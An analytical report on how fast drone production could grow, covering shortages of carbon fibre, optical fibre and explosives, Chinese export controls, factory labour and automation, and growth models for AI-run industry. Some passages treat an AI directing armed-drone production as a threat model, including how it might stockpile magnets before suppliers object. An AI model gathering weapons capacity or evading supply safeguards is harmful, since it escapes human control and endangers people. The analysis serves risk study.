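Drone makers would struggle to get much more carbon fibre quickly, because its factories take years to expand and other industries want their output. CSIS says that the world made nearly 150,000 tonnes in 2025, that the raw material comes mainly from Japan, the United States and China, and that output may triple by 2030. Tripling in five years means doubling about every 38 months, whereas drone output in the war has recently doubled every 8 to 13 months. It is therefore fair to say that carbon fibre "cannot be surged", if that means its supply cannot keep up with a wartime rush.

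Small drones can do without carbon fibre. Feldmann and Keselman's billion drones would have moulded plastic bodies, and Renault is redesigning its attack drone around an injection-moulded body. Larger drones depend on carbon fibre more. Albright estimated that the 500 tonnes a year Russia plans to add at its Tatarstan plant would supply 28,000 long-range drones, which implies about 18 kg each. At that rate, the 60,000 that Russia reportedly aims to build in 2026 would need about 1,100 tonnes, less than 1% of world output. Russia still plans years of construction to make more at home, which suggests that it worries about losing access to the world market.

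### Optical fibre

Each cable-guided drone uses up kilometres of optical fibre, which was in short supply in 2026. TrendForce estimates demand for the year at 577 million km and the shortfall at 180 million km, according to 蘇. Factories are running at 92% of capacity, and stocks have fallen from four months' supply in 2024 to one month's. Prices have risen by between 2.8 and more than 5 times, depending on the type of fibre. TrendForce expects supply to stay tight until at least 2028, because makers draw fibre from glass rods called preforms, and new preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build. Even restarting idle preform lines takes months, according to the consultancy CRU.

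The main cause of the shortage is the building of AI data centres. Their share of world fibre demand was below 5% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and TrendForce puts it at 18–20% in 2026 and 30–35% in 2027. Telecoms companies have responded by signing long contracts. Verizon agreed in September 2026 to buy more than 129 million km of fibre from the American glassmaker Corning between 2027 and 2032.

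Drone makers have to compete with these buyers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* (2026), a representative of the Ukrainian firm BlueBird Tech reported fibre prices up to ten times higher, and Russia had secured 37 million miles (about 60 million km) of fibre. That would equip 3 million drones at 20 km each. Tollast repeats reports that Russian buyers outbid Ukrainians for Chinese fibre even after the sellers had accepted the Ukrainian offers.

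These figures suggest the war uses a large amount of fibre. If 15% of Ukraine's estimated 8.5 million FPV drones in 2026 were cable-guided, they would use about 26 million km. Adding Russia's 60 million km gives 86 million, not far below the 104–115 million km that TrendForce's percentages imply for all data centres. Russia may be using some of its fibre for telephone networks or spreading it over several years, so the true total is probably lower.

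Higher fibre prices have already led Chinese incumbents to expand preform capacity and companies from other industries to enter the market, according to DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026). But data centres will be buying more fibre each year when those factories open. Anyone planning tens of millions of cable-guided drones would run short of fibre early and would have to guide the rest by radio or onboard software.

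### Military explosives

Armed drones need explosives, which the electronics industry does not make. Analyses of drone supply mostly leave them out. Denain and Rivière wrote about robots in general, so they had no reason to include explosives, and CSIS mentions them only briefly and gives no tonnages.

Governments publish little about their output of military explosives, but artillery production gives a rough idea. NATO officials estimated in 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million shells a year. The European Union aimed to reach 2 million a year by the end of 2025, and the United States was making about 40,000 a month, or half a million a year. Together that is about 5.5 million shells a year, which at an average of 9 kg of explosive each would need about 50,000 tonnes, the figure in the table. The estimate leaves out all other countries, including China and North Korea, as well as bombs,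 missiles and mines, so the world total is certainly higher and could be several times as high.

Ukraine's 8.5 million FPV drones would need 8,500 tonnes of explosive at one kilogram each, as much as about 940,000 shells. The 60,000 armed Shahed-type drones that Russia aims to build would need about 3,000 tonnes more, if each carries the commonly reported 50 kg. At the present rate, drones use a substantial part of the explosive that both sides could otherwise put into shells. Making 100 million drones a year would take twice as much explosive as all the shells in the estimate.

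Armies would still need explosive for shells as well as drones. A tonne fills about 110 shells or 1,000 small drones, and Ukraine first turned to drones partly because it was short of shells, so drones have already replaced some shells. But artillery also does things that drones do badly, such as firing in bad weather, and every country that is rearming wants more of it. In October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, who then chaired NATO's military committee, said that the price of a 155 mm shell had risen from about €2,000 to €8,000.

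The West also has few explosives plants. The United States stopped making TNT, the most common military explosive, in 1986. Europe's main maker is Nitro-Chem in Poland, which makes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year and has agreed to sell 18,000 tonnes to the United States between 2027 and 2029. The US Army awarded a contract for a new American plant in November 2024 and expected it to open in 2028. Four years is much longer than any drone factory in the record took, partly because people do not want to live near explosives plants and regulators restrict them accordingly.

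How soon explosives became the limit would depend on how fast their output grew. Suppose drone production started at 10 million a year and doubled every 10 months, near the middle of the recent wartime range. If explosives output stayed at 50,000 tonnes a year, drones would need all of it after about 23 months. The artillery row in Denain and Rivière's table gives a doubling time of 16 months for American and European shells after 2022. If explosives output grew that fast, drones would not use up the supply for about five years. Sustaining that rate for five years is optimistic, because much of the early growth in shells came from existing factories adding shifts, which they could do only once.

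The supply of military explosives would limit an AI as much as a government. These explosives are also one of the easier inputs for outsiders to monitor, because few plants make them and governments own or buy from nearly all of those plants.

### China's export controls

China supplies about 80% of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components, according to Tollast, and it has tightened its export controls in several rounds since 2023. The government says it opposes military use of civilian drones and takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports.

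| Controls | Main items | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, widened later | Some drones and drone equipment | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for US military users |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including two that go into high-performance magnets | In force, with a licence for each export |
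| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, and some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced the latest suspensions in November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the two-month extension as part of a wider pause in trade measures while Beijing negotiates with Washington. Two weeks later, Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that China had also extended its suspension of controls on germanium and related metals. The ban on exports to US military users stayed in place, so the pause changes little for American arms makers.

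Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the truce also never covered the April 2025 licences. European carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks of the April rules, and some now keep stockpiles. Small drone motors may not need dysprosium and terbium, the two heavier metals that makers add mainly to help magnets withstand heat, but licensing delays can hold up magnet shipments in general.

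China's controls have so far slowed the trade in drone parts but not stopped it. Kullab reports that they have caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian firms towards intermediaries in third countries. China has influenced the war without a total ban. President Zelensky said in an interview that China was "slightly" on Russia's side, meaning it was more willing to help Russia than Ukraine, and that for so large a country "slightly" means a lot.

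### Have Ukraine and Russia replaced Chinese parts?

The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from almost 90% at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data that Kullab cites. The share made in China probably fell much less, since many parts recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories. Defence24 puts the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones at about 38% in 2025, down from 100% early in the war.

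Company surveys suggest much less independence. Only 5% of member firms in the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a trade association, said they used no Chinese components, according to the Kyiv Independent. The council's executive director, Ivan Fedirko, called the dependence especially critical for electric motors and a few products such as optical fibre. According to *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, a Snake Island Institute survey found that Ukraine still relied overwhelmingly on Chinese parts. These results are compatible with the customs figures, because a firm that makes 80% of its parts in Ukraine and buys the rest from China still counts as a user of Chinese components, and a motor wound in Ukraine around Chinese magnets counts as Ukrainian.

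Three years ago, the drone maker Vyriy bought nearly 90% of the components for its attack drones from China. Its founder told Kullab that 70–80% now come from Ukraine. But Ukrainian firms assemble batteries from imported cells and motors from imported magnets and copper, and RBC-Ukraine reports that carbon also still comes from China. Ukraine now does most of the later stages of manufacturing itself, but the scarce inputs are in the earlier stages.

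Local production costs more. DroneXL (2026) compares a Chinese motor at about $70 with a Ukrainian one at about $150. These are probably motors for larger models, because four at $70 would cost $280, more than half the price of a new FPV drone. If the same ratio holds for a $30 motor, buying four Ukrainian motors instead of Chinese ones adds about $135 a drone, or more than $1 billion a year across 8.5 million drones.

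Oleksandr Yakovenko of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60% rise in the cost of each drone would cut output by only 38%. The rest of the drop would have to come from parts that Western suppliers could not deliver at any price he considered realistic.

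Ukraine's allies have accepted the dependence for now. By August 2026 Kyiv had reportedly secured an EU exemption that lets it buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026). Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes it as a waiver of EU procurement rules. Local parts have benefits beyond security of supply. One analyst told Kullab that Ukrainian makers can redesign a domestic component in days, while a change can take months to work through a foreign supply chain. That speed matters when jamming makes drones obsolete within a few months.

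Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, according to experts Kullab consulted, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. Most of the evidence comes from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists who took apart a Russian FPV drone found batteries, motors and an unmarked central chip that were at least partly Chinese, according to Inbox.lv. Russian makers often advertise their drones as domestic, but Tollast notes that Chinese brand names are still visible on the motors. Russia has less reason than Ukraine to replace Chinese parts, because it does not expect Beijing to cut off its supply to help Ukraine.

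### Why Epoch AI and CSIS disagree

Denain and Rivière calculate how many drones the world could build if buyers everywhere could redirect supply, while CSIS considers what the United States could obtain if China stopped selling. The first calculation therefore includes Chinese magnets and the second excludes them. This is why the Pentagon could have trouble getting less than a tonne of magnets for its small order even though the world ceiling was 5 billion drones.

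They also cover different drones. Output of cheap quadcopters depends mostly on the supply of consumer electronics. CSIS covers everything up to large military aircraft, so its list includes titanium, aluminium-lithium alloys and infrared detectors that an FPV drone doesn't contain. The aerospace-grade carbon fibre on its list comes from a few firms with special ovens, and a shortage would delay a large surveillance drone long before it affected a workshop that cuts small frames from flat sheet.

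The third difference is how long suppliers have to respond. CSIS looks at the first weeks and months after a supplier cuts off exports, when a factory can use only what it has in stock. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 and suppliers have about three years to respond. They think the world could clearly reach 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, and that 300–500 million is ambitious but physically plausible.

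At the present trend, the world would build about 27 million drones in 2027. Reaching the 100–200 million described as achievable in 2030 would then require output to double every 12 to 19 months, and reaching the 300–500 million described as ambitious would require doubling every 8.5 to 10 months. If output doubled every 8 to 13 months, the recent wartime pace, the world would be building between 180 million and 600 million drones a year by the end of 2030. Parts supply therefore gives no strong reason to think world output could grow much faster than the wartime pace for several years. It also gives no strong reason to rule out growth in the slower half of the wartime range, at least for unarmed drones.

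Which of the two analyses applies to AI-directed production depends on whom the AI could trade with. An AI that ran factories in China, or could buy freely from them, would face roughly the world ceilings, with explosives the tightest limit for armed drones. An AI that suppliers refused to serve would be in a worse position than the United States in 2026, which at least has allies willing to sell to it. Refusing to sell is a weaker safeguard if the AI already has stockpiles. CSIS recommends that the United States keep reserves of magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials, and says they "need not be vast". The magnets for 10 million drones weigh about 400 tonnes and would fit in one warehouse, so a buyer with enough money could stockpile them if it had a few months before suppliers objected.

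## How much of the work can machines already do?

Ukraine and Russia raised drone output largely by hiring more people. Machines make most of the parts, but workers still assemble the drones by hand. How far an AI could manage without those workers depends on how much labour each drone takes and how much of that labour existing machines could do.

### Labour in an FPV drone

The clearest figure comes from Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Volynskyi's *A drone made every three minutes* (2026), a worker there used to assemble four to six drones in a day. Vyriy then divided the job among nine people in a line, each doing one step, and the line now finishes a drone every three minutes. That is 27 minutes of labour per drone, compared with 80 to 120 minutes before (assuming an eight-hour day). The company attributed the gain to reorganising the work and mentioned no new machines.

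Vyriy gave this figure at an industry conference where it was also recruiting, and it covers only final assembly. Other staff prepare parts, test and pack the drones, and run the plant. The factory that Buchatskiy mentioned to ChinaTalk builds 10,000 drones a month. If it has 300 staff working 160 hours a month, each drone takes 4.8 hours of labour.

An older estimate gives a similar number. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's FPV drone production nearly sixfold behind Russia's amidst engineers shortage* (2023) reported that raising output from 50,000 to 200,000 drones a month would require 5,000 more engineers. That is 30 drones a month for each extra engineer, or about 5.3 hours per drone. Productivity has probably risen since 2023, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

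At 4.8 hours each, the 8.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine may build in 2026 would take about 21,000 full-time workers. At Vyriy's 27 minutes per drone, the assembly lines would need only about 2,000. Neither number includes the soldiers who take drones apart and rebuild them near the front, or the people abroad who make the motors and batteries.

A Ukrainian manufacturer told vctr.media that staff were increasingly hard to find and that pay was rising sharply. The same manufacturer spreads production over dozens of small sites for safety. OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a much smaller workshop in a basement apartment in Kyiv. Its organiser knew of at least 15 others like it in the city.

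Small sites make automation less worthwhile, because an expensive machine pays for itself only if it stays busy. Frequent design changes do too. Vyriy says its nine-person line can switch quickly between drone configurations. A robot line would need new programs and often new grippers to do the same.

### Which steps machines do

A drone's chips, circuit boards and battery cells come from some of the most automated factories in the world, and computer-controlled machines cut many of the frames. People then attach the motors and propellers, connect the wiring, and test the drone. Robots handle rigid parts in fixed positions well, but soft cables move when a gripper touches them, which is also why people still make most car wiring by hand.

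The Chinese drone maker DJI is probably well ahead of Ukraine in automation. Buchatskiy mentioned videos in which DJI's drones fly themselves to the next assembly station, and said Ukrainian plants were not at that level yet. Without a published output total, outsiders cannot calculate how much labour each DJI drone takes.

European plants have mostly announced output they have not yet achieved. *Germany to host small-drones production line for Ukrainian forces* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported in January that a new German line would start within months and eventually make 10,000 drones a year. These are not FPV drones and probably take longer to build, but one Ukrainian factory makes that many drones in a month.

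The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* describes a Siemens plant in Amberg, Bavaria, that makes 1,500 variants of industrial controllers. It produces about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. That is among the best records of any electronics plant, but the increase took more than 35 years, so output per worker doubled about every eight years. People still monitor and control production.

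Claims about phone factories need more care. The Chinese company Xiaomi says its Beijing plant can make 10 million phones a year by running around the clock, with machines doing all the key steps. That figure is the plant's capacity, which may be higher than its actual output, and Xiaomi itself decides which steps count as key.

### The workers at Alabuga

A Geran takes more than a hundred times as much labour as an FPV drone, partly because its airframe takes a lot of work to make. Faragasso and Albright (2024) found in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* that many of the steps are simple enough for inexperienced people to learn quickly on the job. Alabuga therefore needed many workers but few skilled ones. In December 2022 one of its managers complained in a leaked letter that it had hired 16 of the 479 people its drone projects needed.

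Russian workers were scarce because unemployment was at a record low and many men were fighting or had left the country. The zone recruited students from its own vocational college, Alabuga Polytechnic, which admits them from about the age of 15. At least 100 of the college's students were in the group that trained in Iran in 2023. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026), students attend classes in the morning and work on the production line in the afternoon, and those who leave must repay tuition, accommodation and other costs.

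A second programme, Alabuga Start, recruited young women from at least 27 countries, most of them in Africa. Advertisements offered a free flight and work or study in fields such as hospitality. About 90% of the women ended up making drones. Some told the Associated Press (*Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped*) about shifts of up to 12 hours, constant surveillance, deductions from their pay, and chemicals that damaged their skin. Plans from early 2023 called for more than 1,100 people on each day shift, over 70% of them students or Start recruits.

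Recruitment has since become a mass advertising campaign. Ukrainska Pravda cites a count of 745 paid placements on 550 Russian YouTube channels, with 338 million views in total. T-invariant's *Every Day I Live My Best Life* (2026) reports that an advertising agency told video makers to avoid the word "drone". A campaign that began in February 2026 instead boasted of the world's largest drone plant and promised first-year students 150,000 to 350,000 roubles a month ($1,850–4,300). In 2024 the college's presentation offered first-year interns 16,500 roubles.

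North Koreans may now be the largest group of foreign workers at Alabuga. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent up to 12,000 workers there, according to The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026). They earn about $2.50 an hour, and their government takes 70–90% of it. A sanctions-monitoring group formed by the United States and its allies put the number of North Koreans in all Russian drone production at up to 25,000, many of them registered as students to get around sanctions.

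These totals come from Russia's opponents, but a Russian court has confirmed that at least one North Korean worked there. Sokolin (2026), in *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility*, found the man's employer in the records of a trial over a stolen credit card.

Alabuga doesn't publish how many people it employs. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the zone created 25,000 jobs in 2025, though some may be outside the drone factory. Bermudez and colleagues counted 67 finished housing units near the factory, enough for about 20,000 workers, while All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026) estimates that there is room for 71,000. The higher figure may include space for people Alabuga has yet to hire, since Ukrainian intelligence puts the planned workforce at 40,000.

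The table uses the 20,000 estimate and assumes that everyone works 160 hours a month.

| Case | Workers | Drones | Hours per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, one person assembling alone (Volynskyi) | 1 | 4–6 a day | 1.3–2 |
| FPV, assembly line (Volynskyi) | 9 | 1 every 3 minutes | 0.45 |
| FPV, whole factory (ChinaTalk) | 300 (assumed) | 10,000 a month | 4.8 |
| Geran, 2023 (Associated Press for workers) | Just under 900 | Under 240 a month | About 600 |
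| Geran and decoys, 2026 (Bermudez and colleagues) | 20,000 (housing) | 5,500 a month | About 580 |

Alabuga's workforce and output both grew more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026, so labour per drone hardly changed. If the estimate of 20,000 workers is about right, Russia expanded by adding people rather than raising productivity. The comparison understates some progress, because Alabuga now makes parts it used to import and many of its students work only half a day. But it also counts cheaper decoys in the 2026 output, which makes labour per armed drone look lower than it is.

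Ukraine's FPV industry and Alabuga, whose output is worth about the same, would then each employ roughly 20,000 people. Labour is a small part of what a Geran costs. At $2.50 an hour, 580 hours of work cost $1,450, or about 2% of the $70,000 that Ukrainian intelligence once estimated for each drone. Even at the 150,000 roubles a month promised to students, labour would be about 10%. Alabuga struggled to find workers at all, which explains why its managers tried so hard to recruit them.

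The quality of the work may have suffered. The Associated Press looked at about 2,000 Shahed attacks in the summer and autumn of 2024 and found that about 95% of the drones hit no discernible target. David Albright suspected that poor workmanship was one cause. Better Ukrainian air defences and Russia's growing use of decoys could also explain the result, so it is weak evidence that unskilled labour lowered quality.

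### Why factories without people have been hard to build

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works there. General Motors tried to create one in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s, hoping to catch up with Japanese rivals. According to The Economist, the robots could not tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the plant.

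Those robots repeated fixed movements and could barely see. If a part was two centimetres out of place, a 1980s robot would close its gripper on nothing and everything downstream would stop, while a person would just reach for the part. Better sensors did not fully solve the problem. Tesla tried to automate most of the assembly of its Model 3 car, and in 2018 Elon Musk admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and that people were underrated.

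Factories without people exist for narrow tasks. The Japanese company Fanuc has long run a plant where robots make parts for other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. Fanuc's engineers can design the product for robots to build because it is their own, and it changes slowly, whereas a wartime drone changes every few months.

Most factories are much less automated. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Firms installed 542,000 robots in 2024, and the association expected annual installations to grow about 7% a year, to 619,000 in 2026.

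### What AI does in factories now

AI helps mainly with planning, checking and design. Hitachi sells a platform that analyses data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can change how the factory runs. Robots at Amberg inspect products as well as assemble them. Siemens and others make "digital twins", detailed simulations of a product or production line that let engineers test changes before touching any equipment. Ukraine's drone makers appear to use less of this. At Vyriy, a person inspects every drone at the end of the line and sends faulty ones back to whoever made the mistake.

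Newer AI models may matter most for robot control. Engineers used to struggle to train robots in simulation, because a change in lighting or an object's shape could make a robot fail at a task it had learned there. Large models trained on camera and sensor data may handle such changes better. Robots are also becoming easier to move from one job to another. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn used robots to fit iPhone home buttons, then reprogrammed them to install microchips.

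If each robot could do many jobs, firms would have less need for long assembly lines in huge plants. The Economist suggests they might spread production over many smaller sites instead. That would suit Ukraine, where automation now favours large factories, the kind Russia most wants to find and bomb.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips and models for robots, said in January 2026 that robotics had reached its "ChatGPT moment". The Economist, however, expects human workers to remain essential for now. Research by Epoch AI, cited by the foundation Coefficient Giving, found that the largest models for robot manipulation are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. Developers could afford far more, so the limit seems to be a shortage of data about physical work.

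Computing power alone would therefore not quickly make an AI good at manual work. But the data shortage could ease fast, because each working robot can record more and simulations are improving.

Trials in which an AI runs a whole business are few and small. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers and customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. Newer models did better in a second trial later that year.

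The losses are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The need for people to move the goods is a more lasting result, because it did not depend on how well the model planned. Factory trials are at an even earlier stage. Rockwell Automation, an American equipment maker, is piloting an autonomous plant at a small site in Singapore, but The Economist gives no output or staff figures for it.

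### How long a new plant takes

Denain and Rivière give six to nine months for a new Chinese factory, but that is a best case, and 10 to 12 months is more usual. Their main example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made trial cars eight months after construction began.

In the West, refitting an existing plant is faster than building a new one, which usually takes two years or more. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its large Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars, and the paper gives 6 to 10 months as the usual range for such work in the United States. In China, refitting saves little time because new plants are built so quickly.

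Construction accounts for only part of the delay, because engineers also have to install and test equipment, work out the production process and train workers. Alabuga's later halls were slow to come into use for much the same reasons. Training need not add much delay, since the paper predicts that most factory jobs will require no advanced skills, and workers can learn while builders finish the plant.

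Drone workshops avoid most of this wait, though Ukraine's biggest FPV makers still needed two to three years to reach large volumes. An AI with plenty of capital might do it faster, since those makers were short of money and orders for much of that time.

### How many robots there are

The world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, and output is doubling only about every eight years. Even so, the number of arms would not limit drone assembly. If one arm could do the work of one person on Vyriy's line, assembling all of Ukraine's FPV drones would take about 2,000 arms working a single shift, or 0.4% of a year's arm production. A billion drones a year would take about 230,000 arms, or 80,000 if they worked around the clock. The rest of the factory's work would take many more, but the main obstacle is that arms cannot yet do everything the nine people on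 Vyriy's line do.

Humanoid robots might eventually do those jobs without anyone redesigning the line, but most cannot yet do much useful work. Makers built only about 16,000 in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

Making humanoid robots takes a lot of labour. RoboFab, the American plant of the robot maker Agility, produces about 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a stated target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière treat 60% of that target as realistic and calculate, from staffing at battery and car plants, that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Agility plans 500 staff for RoboFab's 70,000 square feet, and at that density the same factories would need almost 800,000. They reasonably expect large plants to be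 more efficient, but no humanoid factory has yet shown this.

If every humanoid robot built in 2025 could match a human worker for three shifts a day, they would replace 48,000 workers, a little more than twice the number who may now work at Alabuga.

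## How fast could factories run by AI multiply their output?

Capable robots are still scarce, so any estimate of AI-run production depends on who does the physical work. Three published estimates make different assumptions about this. Denain and Rivière assume people stay in every job. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first and replace them with robots later. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) starts from an economy that no longer needs human labour. All three give doubling times close to a year, similar to the recent wartime pace, but they count different things, and the agreement is partly a coincidence.

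### Human managers and a rush of orders

Denain and Rivière place a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become so useful that buyers want as many as factories can make. With money no longer a limit, they ask how many robots the world could build three years later.

One of the paper's methods applies the growth seen in past demand shocks to today's output. It gives 150–600 million units a year by the end of 2030, but that range covers both drones and wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners. The world made twice as many wheeled robots as drones in 2025, so the top of the range probably applies to wheeled robots. Drone output alone would reach about 130–330 million a year by the same date, starting from the 27 million that the trend implies for 2027 and using the paper's post-shock doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

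Their other method, based on factories and parts, gives the forecasts already mentioned, in which 100–200 million drones a year is achievable, 300–500 million ambitious and a billion hard. Humanoid makers would spend much of 2028 building plants, while drone makers could raise output in the first year.

The paper's extrapolation of present trends to 2031, with no surge in demand, gives about 312 million drones. This seems to contradict its other figures, since output of 16 million drones in 2025, doubling every 33 months, would reach only about 73 million a year in 2031. The 312 million is most likely a running total. Adding up every year's output along the trend gives about 326 million drones ever built by the end of 2031, and the same sum for wheeled robots gives 603 million, close to the paper's 593 million. Reading the 312 million as annual output would overstate production in 2031 more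 than fourfold.

The paper's estimate leaves out robots building robots, which its authors expect would shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. The estimate therefore fits a case where AI only advises people. It is probably too slow if a very capable AI runs the factories and their owners and workers cooperate.

### A tenfold gain, then robots that build robots

Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with AI-directed human labour and multiplies three gains:

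- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and an AI that coached everybody might bring most people close to that level. This gives a factor of 2.
- The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and an AI could run them all that well. This gives a factor of 3.
- People who lose desk jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. This gives another factor of 2.

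The product is 12, which the note rounds to about 10. Forethought expects the gain within a few years. It happens only once, because no gap remains to close after everyone works as well as the best.

Drone makers have already achieved some of this gain. Vyriy's switch to a nine-person line made assembly three to four and a half times as productive, so a factor of 3 is realistic for at least one step of the work. But Vyriy did this without AI, and an AI that took over the line would not get the same gain again. The factor for extra workers also overlaps with past growth, because the wartime doubling times already include a great deal of hiring. Alabuga's workforce, for example, grew more than twentyfold in three years.

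Once robots can do all the physical work, growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. One of the note's two estimates of this speed compares the value of the buildings and equipment in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturers add in a year. The note gives these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but they must be trillions, since US private industry as a whole holds about $27 trillion of buildings and equipment. The formula is also inverted, dividing yearly value added by capital. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about 2.1 years, which matches the note's figure of "about two years", so neither error affects its conclusion.

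That figure is the time the equipment would need to produce its own value. If each new machine started work as soon as it was finished, the stock would double sooner, in about 2.1 × 0.693 = 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Their calculation ignores the cost of human labour, which is roughly half the total, but it also ignores that automated factories can run day and night. They think the second omission is larger. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a further factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

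The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as the average person would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. The authors think this is too short. Robot makers today spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, but if the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to recover that cost in one. Rushed construction also costs more. These corrections lengthen the payback time to one or two years, and free planning by AI shortens it to about one.

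Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and its estimates are not quite consistent. In the main text they expect the number of robots to double on the order of once a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Input-output analysis

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to trace what each industry buys from every other. Leontief explained in Scientific American (1951) that individual transactions are too numerous to follow one by one, so the analyst sorts them into groups. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Planners who feared a war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how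 fast industry could remobilise.

An imaginary economy with only two industries shows how it works. One industry makes steel and the other makes machines.

| To make $1 of output a year | Steel used up | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | None | $1.50 |
| Machines | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose machine makers produce $100 of machines a year, using $50 of machines and $50 of steel. The steel mills need $75 of machines to make that steel, so the economy has $125 of machines. If a tenth of them wear out each year, $12.50 of the new machines replace old ones and $87.50 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 87.50 / 125, or 70% a year. If each new machine immediately starts helping to make others, this growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.7 years, or about 12 months.

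The economy reaches that speed only with the right mix of industries. If steel mills held $100 of the $125 of machines, because people had been buying steel for houses and cars, the machine makers would have the other $25 and could make only $50 of machines a year. After replacements, $37.50 would be left, so the economy would grow by 30% a year until it had built more machine shops.

With hundreds of industries the arithmetic is the same, but a computer has to find the mix of output that grows fastest. Output and its uses must balance, so x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x lists what each industry produces and g is the growth rate. Per unit of output, A is the goods each industry uses up, D is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K is the buildings and machines it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g.

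Binder applied this to the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, assuming that robots and AI replace every worker but production methods stay the same. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries and adds one complication at a time. The table gives its results for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with the usual stops for maintenance.

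| Added to the calculation | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines and materials, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

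Robots make little difference because they cost little compared with the value of the work they would do. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the 11 months in the second row would become 18.

Construction delays matter more, especially when growth is fast. If r is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years, the actual growth rate g solves g = r × e^(−gL). In the two-industry economy, r is 0.7 per year, and a half-year delay cuts g to about 0.54, which lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 15.5. With the same delay, doubling r would raise g by much less than a factor of two, because money and materials would still sit in unfinished buildings for half a year.

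Consumption has the largest effect. It depends on people's choices, so the last row is an illustration, not a forecast. A government preparing for war, or an AI with no interest in human comfort, might reinvest much more.

The results do not depend much on using American data. Across the United States and 15 other rich countries, leaving out two with distorted statistics, a coarser version of the model gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years with free labour. The comparison does not include China, which makes most of the world's drones. In a reply under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said that reliable Chinese data were not available but growth there would probably be somewhat faster, because Chinese industry relies more on labour.

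### Why the first doubling would be slow

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and the United States is far from it. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be 17% in that mix. Construction would have to rise from under 5% to almost 20%.

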